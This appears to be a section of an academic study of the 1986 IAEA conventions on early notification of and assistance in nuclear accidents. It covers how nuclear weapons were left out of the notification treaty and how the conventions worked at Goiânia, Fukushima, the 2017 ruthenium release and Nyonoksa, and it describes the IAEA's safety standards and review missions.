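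Gorbachev may have pursued cooperation on reactor safety to serve his wider diplomacy, including his campaign for a nuclear test ban. The ban appeared in the speech and in both letters, and the embassy suspected that Moscow hoped Western fear of nuclear energy would eventually help its arms control campaign. But this was probably not the main purpose, because Soviet interest in reactor safety continued after Washington refused to discuss a ban. The Soviet Union brought a detailed report to Vienna in August and signed two conventions in September. Gorbachev may still have had the broader aim of proving that agreements with the West were possible at all. Soviet instructions to the negotiators could show whether the test ban was ever more than an opening bid.

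One explanation is that the treaties demanded little: neither government had to close a reactor or give up a weapon. The Voice of America draft maintained that American regulators already passed reports of incidents to the IAEA, so Washington could expect a treaty to change little at home. If this was decisive, the expensive and intrusive proposals should have been dropped during the negotiations, and they were. On 1 May the US House of Representatives had asked for an automatic response by the agency to serious accidents, including site visits, and Gorbachev had suggested international verification. The conventions of September 1986 contain neither. This is the strongest evidence for any of the five explanations, though it explains why the treaties were modest better than why the two governments wanted them.

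The IAEA had prepared two sets of guidelines before the accident (Szasz 1986, *International Atomic Energy Agency*). INFCIRC/310 dealt with mutual assistance in a nuclear emergency. INFCIRC/321 set out which events states should report and how they should exchange information after a transboundary release. The G7 leaders had these guidelines in mind when they asked for a convention, and having them ready helps to explain how governments went from a television speech to finished treaties in little more than four months. Closely matching wording in the conventions would confirm the guidelines' influence. But the guidelines dated from 1983 and 1984, and before Chernobyl governments had been content to leave them voluntary.

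## How nuclear weapons were kept out of the notification treaty

Experts from 62 states met at the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August 1986 to write the two conventions. Iran and Iraq both took part, though they were at war with each other. The experts built on the agency's earlier guidelines, as the Austrian expert confirmed on the last day, but the Argentine expert complained that they had left out some of the advice on which events to report. Deciding which events to report was the hardest question of the four weeks, because it included whether a state would have to report accidents with nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the file that went to member states in September, contains the draft treaties, the rival proposals and a summary of what the delegations said at the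 closing session.

### Where Article 1 draws the line

Article 1 of the notification convention sets the notification trigger, the condition that, once met, obliges a state to report an accident. It has three parts:

1. The accident involves a facility or activity on the treaty's list, under the state's jurisdiction or control.
2. Radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape.
3. The material has crossed or may cross into another state, and could be of "radiological safety significance" there.

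The treaty's list covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", fuel cycle plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, radioisotopes for medicine, industry, farming and research, and the radioisotopes that power some satellites. It does not include warheads or weapons tests. Because the list makes no distinction between civilian and military use, it does include submarine reactors, reactors that make plutonium for warheads, and waste tanks like the one that exploded at Mayak in 1957.

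So the drafters excluded the weapons themselves but kept much of the military nuclear complex in the treaty. The Swiss expert said that no multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear facilities before. The United States supported including them. Its expert said that reactors and fuel cycle plants posed the greatest risk to the public, and noted wide support for covering them whatever their use.

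### The rival texts

Iran made the most explicit proposal, a version of Article 1 that would have applied to any nuclear incident in any facility or activity, "including nuclear weapons or nuclear weapon tests". When that failed, Iran joined Argentina, France, Greece, India, Japan and Spain in proposing that the treaty cover any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on a state's territory or under its control. That wording would have included weapons without mentioning them.

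Two weaker proposals followed in the last days. Mexico, supported by India and six other states, accepted the restricted list but wanted governments to promise "not to act in a manner contrary to" the treaty's purposes if any other kind of accident happened. On 14 August, Spain suggested that states report other accidents as they thought appropriate, which left the decision to the nuclear powers. A fifth proposal, from Austria, Italy and Switzerland, was about when a state would have to report, not about weapons.

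At the closing session, Iran's expert said that two countries had blocked full coverage. In September, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1987), the Iranian delegate named them as the United States and the Soviet Union, and added that only the Soviet Union had later changed its position. Iran was hostile to both governments, but Australia gave a similar account, in which three of the five nuclear-weapon states had initially wanted the widest coverage and two had not.

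If Iran was right, the United States and the Soviet Union began on the same side, against American allies such as France, Japan and Spain. That is surprising, because Gorbachev was campaigning for a test ban and could have embarrassed Washington by supporting a duty to report releases from tests. Moscow apparently put its own interest in weapons secrecy first.

### The argument over weapons

Until 14 August, the American expert had instructions to oppose any inclusion of activities associated with nuclear weapons, "whether implicit or explicit", for reasons of national security. The United States also argued on technical grounds that weapons accidents and releases from tests were not hazardous enough to the public to need detailed treaty duties.

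The technical argument had some basis. A typical weapons accident causes no nuclear explosion, but the bomb's conventional explosives can go off and scatter its plutonium. This happened at Palomares in Spain in 1966, after an American bomber collided with its tanker aircraft and dropped four hydrogen bombs. Two of them contaminated the land around the village, which was serious for residents but on a much smaller scale than fallout across a continent.

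India's expert replied that if nuclear weapons were as safe as their owners maintained, the owners would have virtually nothing to report and no reason to refuse a duty to report accidents. The expert added that no one would have to give away secrets, since other states wanted only immediate notice of an accident, whatever its source.

This answered the technical argument well but the security argument less well. A notification has to include the nature of the accident and, "where appropriate", its exact location, but the United States generally refused to confirm or deny where it kept nuclear weapons. As for weapons tests, the 1963 test ban treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had joined, prohibited underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. A duty to report such debris would have obliged them to report their own violations. It is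 only a guess that the security reasons included either of these, because the American expert had explained them earlier and did not repeat them at the closing session.

### The compromise of 15 August

On the morning of the last day, several experts, including Iran's, asked the chairman, the Dutch ambassador L.H.J.B. van Gorkom, to try once more. He consulted the nuclear-weapon states and those who had written the rival texts, and returned with a short new article. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover, to minimise the radiological consequences. Washington authorised its expert to accept the exact wording. The closing session opened at 4.30 p.m., and by 6.25 the experts had approved both conventions by consensus.

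The convention never uses the word "weapon". Article 3 says that states may report accidents other than those they are required to report, which they were already free to do. The article succeeded largely because each side could describe it differently. The American expert said it merely recognised that states might report other accidents, though he also called it a major concession. Luxembourg's expert was pleased that the treaty had not excluded weapons and tests, but regretted that reporting them was voluntary. Japan's expert hoped that governments would treat the article as "a genuine legal obligation", and Iraq's expert believed it ensured that they would report every accident.

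About twenty delegations said they had wanted a wider scope. Sweden's expert accepted the result with "the greatest reluctance" and expected the public to ask why weapons were missing. India's expert called the drafts "flawed by congenital defects" and complained that some countries would "get away with what they wanted" while everyone else had to conform.

The French expert also regretted the limit, but added that every state implicitly kept the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security. France preferred a broad duty to notify with an unwritten exception, while the United States preferred a narrow duty and voluntary notification beyond it. The two positions differed less in practice than on paper, because under either one a government would have decided for itself what to tell its neighbours after an accident with one of its own warheads.

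Any delegation could have blocked the consensus, and Iran had threatened to. But a treaty on weapons accidents would have achieved little without the two countries that owned most of the weapons. Blocking the consensus would also have left everyone without the reactor warnings they had come to Vienna to secure.

### Italy's objection to the trigger

Italy was the only state that refused to join the consensus on the treaty's scope, and it objected mainly to the conditions for reporting an accident, not to the treatment of warheads. Under Article 1, the state where an accident happens has to report it only if that state judges that the release may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety abroad. Italy's expert argued that this would delay warnings, when early warning was the treaty's whole purpose.

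Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a trigger for notification that left less room for judgement. A state would have had to report any accident that led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population, as well as releases that might cross a border. Some delegations objected that this went beyond the experts' mandate, and the proposal failed.

The proposal would have required the Soviet Union to report the Mayak explosion because it led to evacuations, whereas Article 1 would not have, since the fallout stayed inside the country. At Chernobyl, the proposal would have required a report once Pripyat was evacuated on 27 April, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. Under Article 1, Soviet officials might have delayed reporting by arguing that no significant amount of radioactive material would reach other countries.

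The treaty also does not define "radiological safety significance". Switzerland's expert pointed out that European governments had just applied very different standards to the same fallout, and asked the IAEA to settle on a uniform meaning. Canada supported the request. The Dutch expert claimed that Article 1 contained an implicit understanding that any accident requiring extensive protective measures outside the plant would count. But no state has to accept an understanding that is not in the text. Sweden expected neighbouring countries to agree on precise trigger levels among themselves.

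Even for ordinary power reactors, governments accepted a duty to report but kept the right to judge whether that duty applied.

### What the weapon states promised

Van Gorkom appealed to the five nuclear-weapon states to confirm, at a special session of the IAEA's General Conference in September, that they would report accidents that Article 1 did not cover. He accepted that national security might limit what they said. Iran made its support for the treaty conditional on their answers, and Argentina said it would take them into account.

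All five states spoke on 24 September. The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) contains the Soviet, British and American statements, and its *Record of the Second Plenary Meeting* (1987) contains the Chinese and French ones.

| State | At the closing session, 15 August | At the special session, 24 September |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Is prepared to report accidents with nuclear weapons or nuclear explosions that have significant effects abroad | Is prepared to report all nuclear accidents that threaten a transboundary release |
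| United States | Will voluntarily report all accidents that have or might have transboundary effects | Will voluntarily report any nuclear accident outside Article 1 that has or might have such effects |
| United Kingdom | Intends to report accidents with nuclear weapons | Intends to report accidents at its military installations |
| China | Is prepared to report accidents caused by nuclear weapons | Will voluntarily report accidents outside Article 1 that might have transboundary effects |
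| France | Regrets the limited scope, but reserves the right to withhold information for national security | Will report accidents outside Article 1, on the conditions it set in August |

Three of the five nuclear-weapon states had promised in August to report accidents with nuclear weapons, but none of the promises made in September mentioned weapons. The broad American and Chinese promises must still include weapons accidents, since Article 1 leaves out little else. Other delegations took the promises to cover every nuclear accident. Australia welcomed them in those terms in the IAEA's *Provisional Record of the Third Plenary Meeting* (1986), as did Indonesia in the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987).

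The British promise is harder to interpret. Article 1 already covers a reactor at a military installation, but a warhead on a lorry is not at an installation. The records are summaries and may omit some of the speakers' words, so the missing word does not prove that anyone had backed away from a commitment. Still, the promises were voluntary and differed from one another, and France's had an explicit security exception, so a country near a weapons base could not have relied on them as it could on Article 1.

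India's delegate blamed the defence services of certain countries for the exclusion of weapons. That was an outsider's view, though it fits the instructions the American expert had received.

### Desecuritization or partition

By one interpretation, these negotiations desecuritized reactor safety, which in the Copenhagen School's terms means they moved it out of security and into ordinary politics. In April, Soviet officials had treated the accident at the Chernobyl power station as a state secret. By August, the Soviet Union had agreed to report such accidents, including those at the reactors that made plutonium for its bombs. Governments were handling the issue by bargaining over lists, thresholds and wording.

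Alternatively, the exclusion of weapons can be seen as a partition. Governments left weapons entirely within threat politics so that they could agree on the rest. The American objection worked much as Wæver describes. The United States declared weapons a matter of national security, and the other delegations reluctantly accepted that the subject was not open to bargaining. On this view, the negotiations made reactor accidents an ordinary subject while confirming that weapons were an exceptional one.

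Keeping weapons out also meant that states gave up little by joining the convention. No state had to reveal anything about its arsenal, and the American delegate told the special session that the convention would require no change in American policy. It needed the consent of only three states to enter into force and did so on 27 October, Hans Blix told the United Nations General Assembly. By then, some 60 states had signed the two treaties.

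Partition explains better than desecuritization why the agreement came quickly and why Washington and Moscow took the same side. It explains the inclusion of military reactors less well. If the superpowers wanted to protect military secrets, they could have limited Article 1 to civilian plants. Perhaps they saw little to gain from that, since other countries' air filters would detect fallout from a large accident at either kind of reactor. They may also have kept some discretion over what to disclose. Canada's expert insisted that the words "where appropriate" allowed a state to be vague about an accident's location but not to omit it, and a navy with submarines at sea would have reason to want that option.

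The two interpretations are compatible up to a point. Separating reactor safety from nuclear weapons can allow what Hansen calls change through stabilization, in which the larger conflict continues, and here the change seems to have depended on that separation. Washington accepted the treaty only once its wording imposed no obligations concerning nuclear weapons, so reactor safety could be removed from threat politics only because weapons were not. Article 3 also resembles what Hansen calls silencing, since people living near a foreign weapons base or downwind of a test site gained no right to a warning, and the treaty does not mention the weapons that might harm them.

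The choice of label matters because the two interpretations lead to different expectations:

- If reactor safety had truly become ordinary politics, openness should spread. States would report accidents at military reactors as readily as those at power stations, and voluntary notice of weapons accidents would gradually harden into a duty. A crisis over arms would not interrupt the exchange of safety information.
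- If the agreement was a partition, the line should stay where the negotiators put it in 1986. Trouble would gather around whatever lies close to it, such as naval reactors, plutonium plants or a power station that armies are fighting over. Governments would use their discretion under Article 1 to say little about such cases, and cooperation would last only while each side believed that it revealed nothing useful about its weapons.

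Under both interpretations, we would expect governments to report accidents at civilian power stations in peacetime, so a good record there does not show which interpretation is right. The same problem would arise in judging a similar line between civilian and military AI. The informative cases are accidents at military sites, and civilian plants that become military objectives.

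## How the notification and assistance conventions work and when they were used

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a notification begins when the state where the accident happened judges that Article 1 applies. The plant's operator usually knows first and tells the national regulator, but the convention leaves that step to domestic law. The convention gives no threshold in becquerels or millisieverts to guide the government's decision, and neither the IAEA nor a neighbouring state can make that decision for it.

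Chronicle.lu's *Russian Nuclear Research Centre Reports Serious Incident* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a serious emergency at a Russian nuclear research centre on the evening of 3 December 2026. The centre said the public was not at risk. Under the convention, Russia has no duty to notify anyone if that is correct, and Russia itself decides whether it is.

### From the accident to the neighbours

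Once a government decides that an accident qualifies, Article 2 requires it to notify the IAEA and every state that the release affects or may affect. The notice must go out "forthwith" and give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. More detailed information must follow "promptly", but the convention sets no specific deadline for either step.

Article 5 lists what the detailed information should cover:

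- the facility, the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition and form of the release, and its effective height
- current and forecast weather and water conditions
- radiation measurements from the environment
- protective measures taken or planned outside the plant
- how the release is likely to change over time

Forecasters in a neighbouring country need to know the size and height of a release. In 1986, the Swedes had to infer from a contaminated filter that a reactor was the source. With those data and a weather forecast, they could have calculated where the next rain would bring the fallout down. But the notification convention requires a government to supply only the data it has at the time, and the government can restrict their use by supplying them in confidence.

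The IAEA must forward a notification at once to the convention's parties, its own member states, other states that may be affected and relevant international organisations, and supply the details to those that ask. It has no power to check those details. Every party must have a contact point that can be reached at any hour. The agency's emergency centre began regular operation in 1989, and there were 245 national contact points in 1996, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1998). Governments now post their reports on a website called the Unified System for Information Exchange. According to Energy Jobline's *From Preparedness to Resilience* (2026), the emergency centre has 29 permanent experts and more than 200 other staff on standby.

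Article 6 obliges a state to answer further questions from an affected neighbour, as far as is reasonably practicable. But it applies only to a state already providing information under Article 2, so it does not oblige a government that has never admitted to an accident to reply.

Articles 8 and 9 are meant to fill gaps. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities but borders a nuclear state outside the convention can ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible. Article 9 encourages neighbours to make their own agreements, and the European Community did so in December 1987. Its members must report whenever they take widespread measures to protect the public in a radiological emergency. Austria, Italy and Switzerland had tried and failed to get a similar trigger into the convention. In June 2008 Slovenia went beyond this requirement by sending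 a Community-wide alert about a coolant leak that did no harm outside its Krško plant, but it mistakenly told Austria that the message was an exercise.

A state that fails to report faces no penalty. If another party complains, Article 11 requires the two to consult. After a year, either can take the dispute to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out. Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that more than thirty parties have opted out, including the United States, Russia, China, France and India. Britain and Japan have not, but the opt-out works in both directions, so neither Britain nor Russia can take the other to court over a missing notification.

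OECD-NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* lists 136 parties, up from 80 in May 1998. They include every state with an operating nuclear power plant. The assistance convention has 131 parties, according to OECD-NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*. Both totals include four international organisations, among them the World Health Organization. North Korea signed both treaties in 1986 and declared that it would apply them provisionally, but it never ratified the notification convention.

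### Asking for help

Under the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), any party may ask other states or the IAEA for the specific help it needs, even if the accident happened in another country. The convention is not limited to a list of facilities, and it applies even if no radiation crosses a border. Each state that receives a request must promptly answer whether it can help and on what terms, but it may refuse.

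The requesting state is in overall charge of the work on its territory. The foreign team's leader keeps immediate control of its people and equipment, in cooperation with local authorities. Both sides must keep confidential information secret and use it only for the assistance, which could make a state more willing to let foreigners into a sensitive site. Either side can ask to end the arrangement at any time.

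Helpers may work for free; otherwise the requesting state reimburses them. When deciding whether to charge, under the convention, they must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear plants. The requesting state must also protect helpers from arrest and lawsuits over their work, deal with claims by third parties, and pay compensation if a helper dies or equipment is lost. The rules on claims make an exception for wilful misconduct. These provisions matter to a doctor trying an unproven treatment or a pilot flying over a damaged reactor.

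But states can opt out of these protections too. Verdragenbank's *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* shows that France, Canada and Argentina, among others, have rejected both the immunities and the rules on claims. China accepts the rules on claims except in cases of gross negligence. A team sent to an accident in France would have to settle its legal position with the French government separately, possibly during the emergency.

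The convention also requires states to tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could send. The agency organises these offers through its Response and Assistance Network. In June 2025 it tested the system with a 36-hour simulated accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. Teams from eight countries, including the United States, France and Israel, practised measuring radiation there, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

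### Goiânia, 1987

The first request for assistance involved a radiotherapy machine rather than a reactor. In September 1987 two men took the machine apart in an abandoned clinic in Goiânia, in central Brazil, and sold the parts to a scrap dealer. It contained about 51 terabecquerels of caesium-137, less than a thousandth of what Chernobyl released. The caesium was in a powder that glowed blue, and the dealer gave some of it to relatives and friends. About two weeks passed before a physicist identified the danger. Four people died within weeks, and the authorities checked some 112,000 others for contamination.

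Brazil had no duty to notify anyone. Article 1 of the notification convention covers medical radioisotopes, but the caesium stayed far from any border, and Brazil was not yet a party. The government did ask for help, which the IAEA Bulletin counts as the first use of the assistance convention. The Bulletin reports that some countries sent help through the agency and others sent it directly. Those who came included doctors from the United States and the Soviet Union.

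Brazil was not a party to the assistance convention either. It had signed in September 1986, but Verdragenbank dates its ratification to December 1990. The convention still helped Brazil because it requires the IAEA to respond to requests from any of the agency's member states.

Countries might have received help even without the treaty. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* traces the IAEA's plan for arranging emergency assistance back to 1959, and four Nordic countries signed a mutual assistance agreement with the agency in 1963. The conventions set clearer rules for this existing practice and brought in more countries. By 1998 the agency had coordinated help in nine more places, including El Salvador, Estonia and Russia, whether or not the country had signed.

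### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and knocked out most of the power for cooling its reactors. Three cores melted over the following days. Japan had been a party to the notification convention since 1987. The plant was plainly among the facilities the treaty listed, and by that evening a release was likely. The only arguable condition was whether a release could matter for safety in another state, since the nearest neighbours were hundreds of kilometres away and most of the fallout went over the Pacific.

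Japan did not rely on that argument and informed the IAEA on the day of the earthquake, before the first explosion at the plant. The agency had already contacted Tokyo after its own seismic safety centre reported the earthquake. Other governments learned about the accident from these messages and from television, which showed the first reactor building exploding on 12 March. Stations that monitor for nuclear tests then tracked the radioactive material across the Pacific.

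Japan's problems with sharing information came after its first report. Yukiya Amano, the head of the IAEA and a former Japanese diplomat, publicly asked for faster and more detailed information and flew to Tokyo to get it. Japan had a computer system for predicting where a release would spread, but published its first results only on 23 March. On 4 April the plant's operator began pumping about 10,000 tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the sea to make room for more heavily contaminated water. Foreign embassies received notice at about the time the pumping started, and South Korea complained.

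Some of this was unavoidable, because the plant's instruments had failed and the government did not know the state of the reactors. Article 5 requires a state to provide only the data it has. The delay over the water is harder to excuse, since the operator chose when to release the water. The accident led to a campaign to strengthen treaties, mainly the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

Fukushima is good evidence that a government will use the notification system when it has little to hide. It is weaker evidence about whether the treaty changed anyone's behaviour, because Japan could not have kept the accident secret and had no obvious military reason to try.

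### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

In early October 2017, laboratories across Europe found ruthenium-106, a fission product with a half-life of about a year, in their air filters. The air contained almost no other fission products, which ruled out a reactor accident like Chernobyl and pointed to a plant that processes used fuel. In such a plant, ruthenium can turn into a gas and escape while the other fission products stay behind.

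Weather calculations traced the cloud to the southern Urals. In 2019, some seventy scientists led by Olivier Masson of the French radiation protection institute IRSN estimated that about 250 terabecquerels had escaped on 25 or 26 September. They considered Mayak, the site of the 1957 explosion, the most likely source. The presence of shorter-lived ruthenium-103 showed that the fuel had left its reactor only about two years earlier. Plants normally let fuel cool for longer. Mayak had an order from an Italian neutrino experiment for a very strong cerium source, which required recently used fuel.

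Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, denied that any of its plants had had an accident. Russia's own weather service then published measurements from September that showed ruthenium-106. In one village near Mayak, radioactivity was almost a thousand times the previous month's level. Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burned up in the atmosphere, but the IAEA knew of no satellite carrying ruthenium that had come down. An international commission of scientists met in Moscow in 2018 and could not agree on a source. Russia has never acknowledged a release.

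If the ruthenium did come from Mayak, three of the conditions in Article 1 held: the plant is on the list, the material escaped, and it crossed borders. The fourth, that the release could matter for safety in another country, is doubtful. The concentrations in the rest of Europe were far too low to harm anyone, so Russia could have admitted the accident and still maintained that it had no duty to report it. But a possible effect is enough, and Kazakhstan is only about 200 kilometres from Mayak. IRSN estimated that a release of this size in France would have required protective measures for several kilometres around the site.

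Other governments had few legal options. Russia had provided no information under Article 2, so Article 6 did not oblige it to answer their questions, and they could not take it to court because it had opted out of Article 11. Even the trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted in 1986 would probably not have applied, since Russia announced no emergency measures to protect its population.

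### The explosion at Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees. The Russian defence ministry said that a liquid-fuelled engine had exploded and that radiation levels were normal. The administration of Severodvinsk, a city about 30 kilometres away, reported a brief rise in radiation, then removed the notice from its website. Two days later Rosatom said that its staff had been working on an "isotope power source".

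American officials linked the accident to Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor that Russia was developing. In October a US diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering one of these missiles from the seabed after a failed test. The Russian weather service had by then reported short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum in the air. One of them, barium-139, has a half-life of less than an hour and a half, so it must have come from very recent fission, which fits a reactor rather than a simple isotope source.

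The difference matters legally because Article 1 covers any reactor, even one in a missile, but not a military isotope power source on the ground or at sea. The accident was therefore on the Article 1 list under the American description but not under Rosatom's. Under either description, Russia could argue that the release was too small to matter abroad. Norway found only a tiny amount of radioactive iodine near the border and could not tell whether it came from the explosion.

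No Russian notification has become public. Moscow's voluntary promise of September 1986 made no difference, because it also let Moscow decide whether a release threatened other countries. Britain included its own promise in its 1990 ratification declaration, which explicitly covers accidents to military "facilities or equipment". Russia's declaration, as Verdragenbank reproduces it, deals only with disputes.

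Earthquake and infrasound stations in the test-ban monitoring network registered the explosion. Starting two days after the accident, several of the network's radiation stations in Russia stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing such data was voluntary, which was correct because the test-ban treaty had not entered into force.

### What the treaties changed

The notification convention has been most useful for routine communication. In the year to June 2025, users of the IAEA's exchange website received information from member states on 35 events. Few, if any, of these can have met all the conditions of Article 1, so governments regularly report more than the convention requires. The IAEA Bulletin found that nobody had formally invoked the convention in its first twelve years, although governments had used the agency's emergency centre to share reliable information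 about lesser incidents. In 1988, for example, when its satellite Cosmos 1900 was at risk of falling to Earth, the Soviet Union told the IAEA that it would invoke the convention if necessary.

Notification has a poor record for accidents that a government wants to hide. Russia gave no useful information about accidents in 2017 and 2019. The first probably happened at a plant that had made plutonium for bombs, and the second happened during work on a missile. Both were near the line that negotiators had drawn around weapons, which fits the view that the 1986 agreement separated weapons from other nuclear activity.

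Both failures involve Russia, so they may reflect Russian secrecy in general more than the sites' links to weapons. Russia has also been more open about an accident at a similar site. When a tank exploded at the Tomsk-7 plutonium plant in Siberia in April 1993, Russia announced the accident promptly and let IAEA experts visit, even though the fallout stayed within its borders. Relations with the West were far better then. If politics explains the difference, openness about military sites depends on the state of the rivalry, which is still a problem for safety cooperation when relations are bad.

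An obvious objection to the conventions is that monitoring networks now detect releases without them. Swedish instruments revealed the Chernobyl accident before there was a convention, and European filters picked up the ruthenium without any help from Russia. Governments may therefore need sensors more than promises to notify each other.

Sensors are slower than notification, though. The ruthenium had been in the air for about a week before laboratories raised the alarm. Iodine tablets work best when taken before exposure or within a few hours of it, so a week's delay after a large reactor accident would make them nearly useless. Sensors also cannot detect an accident before anything escapes, whereas Article 1 applies even when a release is only likely.

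The monitoring instruments also belong to governments, which can switch them off or withhold the results. By June 2025, only 54 states were sharing radiation measurements through the IAEA's monitoring system. In 2017 the agency used its contacts with governments to collect ruthenium measurements from across Europe, so the networks work better when a treaty organisation supports them.

The ruthenium case also weakens the argument that governments will report accidents because others would find out anyway. European scientists worked out roughly where and when the release happened, but Russia went on denying it.

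## IAEA safety standards and expert missions

A duty to notify helps only once an accident has happened or looks likely. To prevent accidents, the IAEA publishes safety standards and sends foreign experts to check reactors and regulators against them, but it cannot force a country to accept the standards or the experts.

Article III.A.6 of the IAEA's Statute applies the agency's safety standards to its own operations and to any project that uses materials, equipment or information it has provided. The agency can apply them elsewhere only if a state asks. ElBaradei, Nwogugu and Rames explain in *International law and nuclear energy* that a country that wants the agency's help with a reactor signs an agreement to follow the standards it specifies. For all other reactors, the standards are advisory unless a parliament or regulator writes them into national law.

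### The reactor codes and the attempt to make them binding

The programme that began in 1974 produced five codes of practice for power reactors, and the agency issued them in 1978. They covered the organisation of regulators, the choice of sites, design, operation and quality assurance. More than 60 guides explained how to follow them. Many governments drew on the codes for their own rules, but the RBMK design was older than the codes, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could require changes to it.

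In October 1986, officials discussed the IAEA's safety codes at a closed meeting in Vienna. Leonid Konstantinov, the Soviet head of the agency's nuclear safety department, hoped the codes could become legally binding standards, which fitted Gorbachev's proposal for international verification. According to *Visit Report*, a British participant's note (Hayne 1986), other delegates strongly resisted making them binding, saying the codes were a minimum that countries could agree on because it embarrassed none of them. Sweden, however, wanted to go further than Konstantinov and set binding numerical limits.

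Delegates who opposed binding safety codes had a reasonable argument. A government with old reactors can accept a demanding code if it is free to ignore it, but has a strong reason to weaken the draft if the code will become law. The IAEA revised the codes in 1988 and kept them voluntary. Governments later included some general duties that draw on the standards in the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

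### How a standard becomes a national rule

The standards now have three levels:

- The Safety Fundamentals are one short document from 2006. It sets out the aim of protecting people and the environment from radiation, and ten principles. Under the first principle, the prime responsibility for safety lies with whoever runs the facility.
- Safety Requirements describe what "shall" happen, though the word creates no legal duty by itself.
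- Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements and use "should".

One of the requirements goes back to Chernobyl. INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the accident, and senior managers are now supposed to commission regular assessments of the safety culture in their own organisations. This requirement is part of a standard called *Leadership and Management for Safety*, which went through the usual steps:

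1. The agency's staff wrote a short proposal explaining why a new standard was necessary. Committees of national experts and the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior regulators, had to approve it. Every member state may attend the committees' meetings, the IAEA reports.
2. Experts wrote a draft, governments commented on it, and the committees reviewed it again.
3. The commission endorsed the text. A guide can then go to publication, but a requirement also needs the approval of the agency's Board of Governors, on which the United States, Russia and China all sit. The board gave it in June 2016, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Adopts New Facility Safety Standards* (2016).
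4. National regulators decided what to do with it. Finland's regulator reissued its own guide on the subject in 2019 under the same title. A Finnish operator must follow such a guide unless it can convince the regulator that another solution is just as safe.

Only the last step created a legal duty, and each country takes it separately, so rivals can write the rules together without giving one another any power. They were still doing so in the year to June 2025, when the commission endorsed seven drafts and the agency worked on translating 30 guides into Chinese and nine into Russian.

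### A common scale for accidents

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), so that officials could quickly tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event on the harm to people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the facility, and how many layers of protection failed. The highest of the three ratings determines the level.

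The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) compares releases by converting each radioactive substance into the amount of iodine-131 that would do similar harm. One becquerel of caesium-137 counts as 40 of iodine-131. UNSCEAR estimates that Chernobyl released 1,760 petabecquerels of iodine-131 and 85 of caesium-137, so these two substances alone are equivalent to 1,760 + 40 × 85 = 5,160 petabecquerels of iodine-131. Level 7 begins at around 50. The Japanese authorities' early estimates for Fukushima were between 370 and 630, so both accidents are rated Level 7 although Chernobyl's release was roughly ten times as large.

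The country where a nuclear event happens rates its severity, and the IAEA cannot overrule the rating. Japan first rated Fukushima at level 4, then at 5, and did not raise it to 7 until a month after the tsunami. Russia never acknowledged the 2017 ruthenium release, so that event has no official rating. If the estimate of 250 terabecquerels is right, it would probably be level 5, the same as Three Mile Island and Goiânia.

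### Missions to power plants

The agency founded its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) in 1982, before Chernobyl, and sent the first one to the Kori plant in South Korea in August 1983. An agency brochure in Hayne's file lists the countries that had hosted a team by 1986, including France, Yugoslavia, Brazil and Pakistan, but neither superpower. At the October meeting, an agency official remarked pointedly that Italy had just offered a gas-cooled reactor for review, but nobody else had volunteered a gas-cooled or fast reactor. The United States admitted a team to its Calvert Cliffs plant in 1987, and the Soviet Union followed in 1988 at Rovno, in Ukraine.

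A mission starts when the government requests it. Experts from other countries and from the IAEA spend two to three weeks at the plant, where they watch staff work, interview them and read their documents. They look at management, training, operations, preparation for accidents and safety culture. They then report recommendations, weaker suggestions, and good practices that other plants could copy. The IAEA stresses that this is not a regulatory inspection and that the team does not judge the plant's overall safety.

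In November 2026, Chinese and American experts served on the same team at South Korea's Shin Kori 2 reactor. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission sees commitment to safety at Shin Kori 2* (2026), the team recommended better protection against ordinary industrial accidents and the spread of contamination, and praised a virtual training system in which control room staff and field workers practise together. A rival would learn little from these findings beyond how a Korean power station is run.

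The agency sends the final report to the government that asked for the mission. For 90 days only the agency, the operator and the regulator may see it. According to the IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?*, it then becomes available unless the host country objects. About 18 months after the mission, three to five experts usually return to see what the plant has done about each finding.

In 1986 the IAEA added a service for investigating accidents and near misses. Its brochure said that plants too often stopped looking once they had found the direct cause, and replaced the part or person that had failed. The Soviet report on Chernobyl, presented two months earlier, had much the same fault.

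### Missions to regulators

Since 2006, Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) teams have examined national regulators in a similar way, also only at the government's invitation. They look at whether the regulator has enough qualified staff and enough power and independence under the law, and at how it licenses and inspects facilities.

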